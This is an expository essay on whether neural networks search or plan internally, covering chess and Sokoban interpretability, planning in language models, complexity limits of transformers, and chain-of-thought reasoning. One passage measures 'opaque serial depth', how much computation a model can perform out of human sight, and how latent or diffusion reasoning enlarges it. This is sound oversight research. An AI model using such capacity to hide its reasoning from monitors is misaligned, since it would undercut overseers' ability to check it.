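This experiment is close to the test for search in the narrow sense. The shift suggests that B's score depended on a later move in B, and A's on a later move in A. Choosing the higher of two such scores amounts to a very small search. But the shift doesn't show that the network compares the lines before its last step. That step turns the scores of all moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. The effects were also smaller than those for single lines, and they come from positions that Cruz picked for having two good moves.

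A more serious gap in the evidence concerns the opponent's moves. A search in a two-player game has to work out the opponent's best reply. But neither study found that patching the squares of the opponent's moves had a similarly large effect, unless the player's own moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious. Cruz's probes did find information about the replies, which the network may use in a way that patching doesn't detect. So far, there is no evidence that Leela's network compares the opponent's options as minimax does.

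Cruz admits that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The difference matters less than it sounds for the question of look-ahead, because a learned pattern that includes a future move and influences the present one already goes beyond rules of thumb about the current position. The difference would show in unfamiliar cases, where a general procedure should still work but a stock of patterns might not.

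### Right answers that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network often doesn't play the winning move even when look-ahead finds it. They fed the activity after each layer directly into the part that produces the move probabilities, to see which move the network would play if it stopped there.

The network plays badly through most of its layers when read out this way. Its Elo rating is 1,117 three layers before the end, then rises to 2,268. The head that carries information about future moves back to the first one is in these last layers. This is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the late improvement, but doesn't prove it.

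The last layers also make some answers worse. Sandmann and colleagues applied Jenner and colleagues' filters again, this time keeping puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The failure came later. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them the network instead chose a quiet move, one without a check or a capture. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour moves that keep the king safe and reduce the opponent's threats.

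To counter this preference, they pushed the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of push raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

The result shows that the preference for safety can outweigh a line the network has already found. But I would not read the 71.7% as the share of errors that this preference causes. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so any push towards bold play should help. In the general set, steering also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it, where there was no earlier answer to restore.

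Sandmann and colleagues found that the search used in training, when run on the forgotten puzzles, gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the right move, so the training objective did not cause the mistakes. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in most games and applied it where it doesn't.

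Leela's network also outputs a value for each position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher value to the position after the right move than to the position after the move it chose. A program that searched one move ahead, by running the network once on each of these two positions and comparing the values, would therefore nearly always pick the better move. A single pass evidently doesn't make that comparison reliably, even though the same network produces both the move choice and the values.

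### A checkmate that got 28.8%

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole computation of a newer Leela network. They trained additional models to break the network's activity down into *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as "an opposing rook covers this square". They then switched features off one at a time to trace which ones raise or lower the probability of a given move. They call the resulting chain of features a reasoning pathway, although the method would produce such a chain whether or not the network was reasoning.

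Rival moves had mostly separate pathways. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-ranked moves in a position. On average, only 7.05% of all the features in the two sets appeared in both. The overlap was 1.63% when the network scored one move well above the other and 8.39% when it scored them about equally. Features also influenced other features in their own pathway far more than those in the rival pathway.

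So the network evaluates rival moves in parallel, which is part of what a search requires. But some of this separation is built into the network's design, because it computes each move's score only from the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Many of the features Lin and colleagues describe also concern attack and defence in the present position. Such parallel pathways could equally belong to a search or to many rules of thumb working side by side.

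In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture with check. A program that tried each legal move and tested for checkmate would always find the mate.

The network does process some of the relevant facts. One feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends, and h7 isn't among them. When Lin and colleagues copied that feature's activity onto h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. We'd expect this if the network checks whether Black could recapture.

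But the probability also depends on whether White has a pawn on g2, which should be irrelevant. Without that pawn, the network gives the mating move 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that without the pawn, the network treats the white queen as unprotected and gives more probability to moving it, which would mean it plays the right move partly for the wrong reason. This is a single position, and the network solves nearly all mate-in-one puzzles, but the failure is hard to explain if the network reliably follows each candidate move to its result.

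Sutskever's argument, combined with Fridman's view of reasoning, implies that a forward pass can contain look-ahead. Together, these four studies support that prediction in chess, but they don't test it in Go, which was Sutskever's example. Go networks learn in much the same way, so look-ahead seems likely there too, but Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour it unusually strongly.

### Plans that grow over time in Sokoban

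The clearest evidence of something like search comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines this network, which learned the game by trial and error, with no search program and no built-in model of the rules.

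This network is recurrent. Before each action it runs through its three layers three times, and it carries the result over to the next step. If it stands still for five steps, it gets fifteen extra rounds of computation on the same puzzle. A chess network that chooses a move in one pass can't add computation this way.

Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn on the grid, these predictions form paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which resembles a parallel search from both ends. In some levels, the network extends a direct path, drops it when it turns out to be blocked, and builds a longer one. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each round, as expected if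 it was still improving its plan.

To test whether the plans guide the player's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and used the probe to write the long one into the network's state. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

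This counts as search only if the network compares plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and defined search much as the narrow sense does. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in circles before a push it can't undo, while its plan changes faster than usual. But they found no sign that the network assigns each plan a value, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search.

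But a later study of the network's weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that particular parts of the network's state directly record which way a box will move from each square. The weights between these parts extend a path one square at a time. The network also does a simple form of backtracking, in which an obstacle produces negative activity that travels back along the path and erases it, so that another path can replace it.

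Taufeeque and colleagues also found a mechanism for choosing between paths. In a level with two equally good routes, both appear in the network's state at first. Each suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. This mechanism meets the narrow sense of search because there are two alternatives, each has a strength, and the choice depends on those strengths.

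The strengths are a crude evaluation, however, because they don't reflect how long a route is, even though the player loses a little reward with every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects a box to its target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the player take the longer of two routes.

So a neural network can learn to search without being programmed to. But this network builds its plans over many rounds, so it fits Sutskever's remark that future networks might be "a little bit more recurrent" better than his claim about a single pass. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, but the detailed account of competing paths comes from the recurrent one.

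### Planning inside language models

Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes poetry. They had set out to show that it chooses each word without planning the rest of the sentence, which is possible in principle because a language model writes one token per pass.

In the experiment Hanna and Ameisen describe, the model continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers changed that feature, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed, so the model had selected the final word in advance and was writing the line to fit it.

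Hanna and Ameisen turn this into a two-part definition. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one. In their simplest example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", the model has to take account of a word it hasn't written yet.

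They tested the open Qwen-3 models at several sizes. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active one word early, and switching them off made "an" less likely. This is look-ahead within a single pass, though only by two words.

Rhymes require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen models did much worse on them. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the words in the original second line did. The models mostly started the second line with little planning and then, near its end, retrieved the required sound from the first line.

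Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes can mislead here. They studied three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break, just before the second line begins, could predict the coming rhyme. They then patched in the activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, even one with 70 billion parameters. The other models contained the information at the line break but relied on the last word of the first line.

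Other results depend on what researchers count as planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on the evidence that steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen also require the earlier words to make the planned word a better fit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) classifies the small model Gemma-2-2B as improvising on the same rhyming task that Claude planned. Gemma also finds a rhyme, so a finished couplet doesn't show whether the model planned or improvised it.

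None of these experiments shows a model comparing two possible rhymes and choosing the better one. The nearest evidence is in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much information a model's internal states share with different continuations, in tasks such as finding a path through a network of points. The states carried information about correct answers that the model did not go on to give. This is a statistical relationship, like those found with probes, so it doesn't show that the model scored these alternatives or that they affected its choice.

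Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might develop late in language models because of how they are trained. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written itself. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so failing to plan for "accountant" does little harm. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own writing has to continue from its own mistakes, so it benefits more from planning.

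## What a fixed number of layers can compute, and what extra steps add

Unlike the recurrent Sokoban network, a Go or chess network that chooses a move in one forward pass can't use extra computation on a hard position. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, limits what any such network can do.

### Depth and width

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so if step B needs the result of step A, the network has to do B in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the network can do in a row in one pass. A network with the same number of layers can still do more total work if its layers are wider, because each layer does many calculations in parallel.

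Many long calculations don't need a long chain of steps. To add eight numbers, we can add four pairs at once, then add the results in two pairs, then add the last two. That takes three rounds instead of the seven we'd need adding one number at a time, and a million numbers take only 20. But suppose we square a number, divide by some fixed number, keep the remainder, square that, and so on. We need each result before we can start on the next, and nobody knows a good shortcut.

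In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind broke Google's Gemma 3 language models down into elementary operations with at most two inputs each, and counted the operations on the longest path from input to output in a single pass. The path has at most 4,490 operations in the model with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 in the one with 27 billion, so the limit is only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large.

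Width can replace depth completely if size is no limit. A table that lists the right output for every possible input, like Block's conversation machine, takes few steps to consult, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the input. Theorists therefore ask what a network can do with both few layers and a reasonable size.

### What the theorems say

The theorems compare neural networks to Boolean circuits, which are made of gates that work on 0s and 1s. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth solve it for inputs of every length $n$, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial such as $n^3$. Majority gates make counting easy, so TC0 includes parity, the problem of deciding whether the input contains an odd number of 1s.

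Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then asked what changes if the transformer can write $t(n)$ tokens before it answers. Their result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

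$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The proof of the left half constructs a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine and looks back at earlier tokens to recover what the machine has stored.

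| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, the class P |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.

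*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. With $T$ written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. Roughly, the transformer can write down the output of one gate at a time, and each new gate needs only values already in the text.

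*On the Expressive Power of Transformers (2026)*, an overview of the field, puts essentially all known results for transformers without written steps inside TC0. But the comparison between writing and not writing depends on several assumptions:

- Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text.
- Their positive results also need an idealised transformer, with attention that spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and a slightly altered normalisation step. The upper limits hold without these changes.
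- The theorems concern what some setting of the weights can do. Training may never find that setting.
- TC0 has to be smaller than P. Most theorists believe this, but it is unproved. If the two classes were equal, a transformer without written steps might be able to solve everything that it can solve with polynomially many.

### Five cups and a long list of shuffles

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and we get a list of instructions for rearranging them. What is the final order?

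| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two cups | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the middle three | E C A B D |
| Swap the first and last cups | D C A B E |
| Move the first cup to the end | C A B E D |

A transformer can follow a list of shuffles of any length if it writes out the order of the cups after each one. Each line depends only on the line above it and one instruction, so every step takes the same small amount of work. The row of five cups is a finite-state machine with $5! = 120$ states, one for each possible order.

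A transformer that answers in one pass can't write these lines, but it doesn't have to follow the shuffles one by one. The first two shuffles together are equivalent to a single shuffle that turns A B C D E into E B A C D. The network can combine shuffles 1 and 2 while it combines shuffles 3 and 4, then keep combining the results in pairs. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

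Without majority gates, it has been proved that no method can use the same number of rounds for every list. With majority gates, Li and colleagues describe this impossibility as widely conjectured. The problem is hard because the order of the instructions matters. If every shuffle only rotated the row, the network could add up the rotations in any order and take the remainder after dividing by five.

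He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem that uses only the 60 orders reachable by an even number of swaps. They helped the networks that answered in one pass by giving them the correct order after every shuffle during training.

| Layers | Shuffles tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

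These limits stayed about the same however long the list was. Networks that wrote out every intermediate order were always right on lists of up to 128 shuffles, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced the written orders with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

A network with 8 layers that tracks 110 shuffles must be combining many of them in parallel. But if each extra layer doubled the number of shuffles a network could track, going from 4 layers to 8 would raise that number from 30 to 480, so training evidently doesn't make the best use of the layers.

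Two other results from the study support this conclusion. A circuit of fixed depth can solve a related problem with 60 states, but the networks that answered in one pass got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 steps. Networks that wrote down only some of the intermediate orders did no better than guessing. The theory doesn't predict this failure. A network that can track 30 shuffles in one pass has enough depth to write the order after every second shuffle, so these networks probably failed to learn how.

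### From growing inputs to a fixed board

If the conjecture holds, the theorems imply that any given network will fail on a long enough input, but they don't establish how long that input must be. They rule out nothing for a board of fixed size. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a very shallow circuit could in principle store the best move for each. We therefore can't use TC0 to determine what Leela's 15-layer network can do on an 8×8 board.

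There can be a large gap between the theorems and practice, as with parity. By a classic theorem, parity isn't in AC0, so a transformer with fixed-precision numbers must fail at it on long enough lists. But Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough at the lengths they tested.

A wide network can also examine the branches of a game tree in parallel. A minimax search $d$ moves deep needs roughly $d$ rounds to generate the positions and $d$ more to carry the values back, no matter how many branches there are. But the network must be wider to handle more branches at once. With 35 legal moves per position, a full search has about 1.5 million lines after four moves and 53 million after five. Leela's network has only 64 lists of numbers to work with, so it could follow only a small selection of lines. This fits the look-ahead that researchers have found in it, which covers a few moves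 along one or two lines.

Monte Carlo tree search is harder to fit into a single pass because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. A network that copied a search of 1,600 simulations would need 1,600 sequential rounds of computation, many more than AlphaGo Zero's 81 layers allow. When AlphaGo Zero's network gives the same answer as the search, it must be using a method that takes fewer sequential steps.

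### Language models that have to answer at once

The cup problem is artificial. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests whether language models run into similar limits on ordinary questions. The model has to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. One two-hop question is "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

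GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Newer models did much better, especially when meaningless filler tokens (here, the numbers from 1 to 300) were placed between the question and the answer.

| Model | Filler | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 46% | 18% |
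| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. The results for Gemini are a little less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

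Adding one step that depends on an earlier result can make a question much harder for a model. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were right in all 128 attempts when asked to add the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. A model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. Greenblatt also asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead), which requires a look-up after the addition. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. On a larger set of similar questions, adding the final look-up reduced Opus 4.5's accuracy from 85.7% to 7.3% and Gemini's from 89% to 36%.

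The network seems to be running out of layers here, but it has enough for at least three dependent look-ups when the facts are in the prompt. In another of Greenblatt's tests, the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, and Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Recalling facts from its weights seems harder than finding them in the prompt, perhaps because recall takes more layers.

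How a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning (2024)* describes models, including GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through extra training. Without writing out intermediate steps, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Both tasks took the same number of hops, so depth alone can't explain the failure.

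Greenblatt also tested Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy problems from mathematics competitions:

| How Opus 4.5 answered | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 45% |
| Immediately, after filler | 51% |
| After up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 90.6% |

Written-out reasoning doubled the score, while filler added six points. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting, which suggests that the gain from filler comes from the extra tokens rather than their content.

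Filler gives the network more positions to work in, but each position still goes through the same layers. The extra positions could help with arithmetic, where the network can work on several parts of a sum at once. The gain on three-hop questions is more surprising, since each hop depends on the one before. The network may be looking up the next fact for several candidates before it has worked out which one is right, for example the elements with atomic numbers 85, 86 and 87 while it is still working out Tesla's age. The extra positions would then make up, to a small extent, for the lack of extra layers, but Greenblatt's tests don't show whether this happens.

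He and colleagues ran a similar comparison on open models. They let each model finish its reasoning, then replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this cut the scores of four models by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points.

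He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models the cup problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after reasoning, while no model got above 3% without it. They present this as support for their theory, but I don't think depth explains the gap. Without reasoning, the models did just as badly on versions that a shallow circuit can solve, and a 4-layer network trained for the task can easily handle four steps. More likely, the Qwen models had never learned to solve this kind of problem in one pass.

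### Repeating computation without writing text

A network can also take more steps without writing text. A looped network runs the same block of layers several times before it produces any output. In latent reasoning, a language model feeds its last list of numbers back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. Both methods let later computation build on earlier results, as written steps do, but nobody can read the intermediate results directly.

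Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* to measure how much a model can do out of sight. It is the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read, such as the tokens in a written chain of thought. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, lists of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, it grows roughly as

$$L(\log T + \log D).$$

If recurrent blocks carry information from each token to the next, the depth grows as $(L + T)\log D$. This is a large increase for a long text, because depth now grows linearly with $T$ instead of logarithmically. Latent reasoning can add even more depth, since every hidden step is another complete pass through the layers.

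*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* applies this measure to DiffusionGemma, a language model that revises a whole block of text over 48 steps. If the drafts between steps are unreadable, the longest hidden chain has up to 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If people can read the drafts, the longest hidden chain has at most 23,571 operations, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma's room for hidden reasoning therefore depends almost entirely on whether people can read its drafts.

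These figures are upper limits on the length of a computation, and a model may not use the extra steps for anything that resembles reasoning. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one step of a diffusion model is in TC0, the whole process stays in TC0 even with unlimited steps. A well-trained diffusion model converges on its final output, so a fixed number of steps comes close to that output, and further steps mostly refine it. The theorem doesn't cover models trained for a different objective, or outputs that become more complex as the input grows.

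He and colleagues add that any *fixed* number of loops or latent steps also leaves a transformer in TC0. It can escape this limit only if the number of steps grows with the problem. But as we have seen, we can infer little from membership in TC0 about inputs of ordinary size. A looped network that runs its layers 50 times is still in TC0, but it could solve much longer cup problems than the same network could in one run.

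### Is more serial computation necessary for progress?

Liu and colleagues apply these ideas to machine learning. They predict that for many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, more parallel computation isn't enough, and progress requires more steps in sequence. They call this the *serial scaling hypothesis* and illustrate it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, we can fill in many of the blanks independently, so ten people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra people don't help much.

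The theoretical case for extra steps is that some problems in P seem to have no fast parallel solution. Liu and colleagues prove this for certain artificial decision problems, in which even choosing approximately optimal actions takes many sequential steps, but their proof assumes another unproved separation of complexity classes. They also point out that an arithmetic word problem is a network of quantities, each calculated from others, much like a circuit that has to be evaluated gate by gate.

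Their best practical evidence comes from language models solving mathematics problems. When a model can generate only a fixed number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning does better than several short attempts followed by a vote. Both methods use about the same amount of computation, so the advantage must come from how the model uses it. On a task that involved controlling a simulated humanoid, a network with 8 layers also outperformed one with 4 layers that were 16 times as wide.

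Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument concerns the worst case. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most of the examples people care about have a parallel shortcut, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A Go player, for example, only has to choose better moves than the opponent, not perfect ones.

They also cite Hex, where more tree search improves play at every level of training. But extra search increases both total computation and the number of sequential steps, so this result doesn't show which of the two improves play. Jones's Hex results also suggest that more training could replace the extra steps taken during play.

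## Whether the written-out reasoning of language models is search

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has more computing steps than a single forward pass, but it doesn't have to use them to search. For example, it might write a proof straight through, and the text would then contain no alternatives.

Researchers often study this question with CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the target is 24. A player who starts with 3 + 5 = 8 has 6, 8 and 8 left, and no combination of these makes 24. The player then goes back and tries 3 × 8 = 24, which leaves 5, 6 and 24. This works, because 6 − 5 = 1 and 24 × 1 = 24. There are six possible pairs of numbers at the first step, three at the second and one at the last, with four operations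 for each pair, so the search tree has $(6 \times 4)(3 \times 4)(1 \times 4) = 1{,}152$ paths.

A language model can end up working through such a tree in at least three ways:

- *Outside search.* A program asks the model for possible next steps, asks it to rate them, and keeps track of the tree.
- *Imitated search.* Researchers record a search program's work as text, dead ends included, and train a model to write such records itself. Stream of Search (2024) did this with CountDown.
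- *Reward-trained reasoning.* Developers reward the model for correct answers and leave it free to write anything before the answer. Reasoning models learn this way.

### A program that searches over a model's proposals

The best-known method for searching with a language model under the control of a separate program is Tree of Thoughts, from 2023. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) describes a version in which the model rates every state reachable in one step, the program keeps the five best, and the process repeats to a fixed depth. As in AlphaGo, the model supplies quick judgements and a program written by people does the searching. So when such a system solves a puzzle, we learn little about whether the model could have reasoned its way to the solution alone.

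Herr and colleagues give the model more control. At every step, their program prompts it to choose between continuing on the present path and trying another. If the model chooses another, the program fetches the highest-rated untried step from a list. On CountDown and small Sudokus, this method did better on the harder puzzles than Tree of Thoughts and MCTS. Part of the reason is that MCTS needs a well-chosen exploration constant, the $c$ in AlphaGo Zero's selection rule. With GPT-4o, raising this constant from 0.5 to 1 cut MCTS's overall score from 7.20 to 5.39. The new method is still explicit search, since the program keeps the list, but the model's choices replace the selection rule.

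An outside search can also work on a much smaller scale. Reasoning models often open a step with a word like "Wait" or "So", which steers what follows. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a larger model choose only these opening words for a smaller one. The chosen words made up 2.9% of the text, yet average accuracy rose by 6.2%. They then built a program that compares the possible openings one step ahead. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.5 points on average and shortened its text by 22.6%.

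Ling and colleagues conclude that ordinary written reasoning lacks foresight, because the model commits to a direction without comparing it with others. The first experiment supports this well. The second is harder to interpret, because every method had to finish within 4,096 tokens. Some of the unaided model's answers probably reached that limit before they were complete, in which case shorter text would raise accuracy even if the reasoning got no better.

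### One chess model, with search outside and inside its text

The most direct comparison between these arrangements comes from Google DeepMind. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters only on text records of board games. The chess records contained 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion move values from Stockfish.

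The model can reliably do three things: write out the position that results from a given move, list the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and name the move to play. On randomly generated boards unlike those in any normal game, it still wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time. Between moves 20 and 50 of its test games, almost none of the positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain its play.

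Schultz and colleagues set up outside search by connecting the model to an MCTS program. The program uses the model, rather than the rules of chess, to predict the board after each move. MuZero's search similarly relies on a learned model, but people can read the positions this model predicts.

| How the move is chosen | Chess rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2,923 | |
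| MCTS, 100 simulations | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| MCTS, 250 simulations | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
| MCTS, 500 simulations | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| MCTS, 1,000 simulations | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| MCTS, 2,000 simulations | 3,209 | 729 seconds |
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | 3,474 | 2 seconds |

These ratings are not comparable with the earlier ones for chess networks. The ChessBench transformer was rated 2,299 in its makers' own tournament but 2,926 on this scale, level with the model without search. Schultz and colleagues also warn that the ratings with search are inaccurate, because the scale comes from blitz chess and a program that needs six minutes for a move could not play blitz. The ratings from their own tournament avoid that problem, and they show that 100 simulations added 68 points and 1,000 added 266. Against the same model without search, those gains correspond to expected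 scores of about 0.60 and 0.82.

Schultz and colleagues describe 100 to 1,000 moves per decision as comparable to what human players consider. The lower figure is closer to human play, since de Groot's grandmasters rarely looked at more than a hundred continuations. When the model searches about that many moves, the search helps only a little, and most of the playing strength comes from the model's quick judgement.

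To have the model search within its own text, they trained it further on written-out minimax trees. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each point and how many levels deep to search. The model then writes out the whole tree, with a value for each move, followed by its choice. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after writing out its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

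Playing strength rose with the size of the tree. The largest tree in these tests was four moves wide and two levels deep, so it had at most 20 positions beyond the current one, far fewer than the smallest MCTS run. Schultz and colleagues also stopped these games once one side was clearly winning, because this version of the model sometimes moved pieces aimlessly in won positions. We therefore can't tell from this experiment which kind of search works better for the same amount of computation.

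It does give a clear case of one network searching with no program outside it. The text contains rival moves, the opponent's replies and a value for each, which is more than anyone has found inside a single pass of Leela's network. But people designed the procedure and supplied at least hundreds of thousands of examples of it, so Marcus's complaint that AlphaZero's tree search did not emerge from learning applies here too. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) goes further by training a model on complete search trees, with special markers for the branches, so that the model can extend one branch without interference from the failed ones.

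### Reasoning rewarded only for its results

Nobody supplied search records to R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its training started from an ordinary language model. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a simple rule checks each one, for example by comparing it with the known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. An answer earns a reward $r_i$ for being correct, and a further reward for keeping its reasoning and its final answer in separate marked sections. The training program then computes how much better each answer did than the others:

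$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, then leaving aside the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of correct answers more likely and the text of wrong answers less likely. The formula has no term for considering alternatives, checking or going back.

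During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The finished model, R1, also writes more for harder problems, from fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1 to more than 18,000 for the hardest competition problems. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero's network runs the same number of layers every time.

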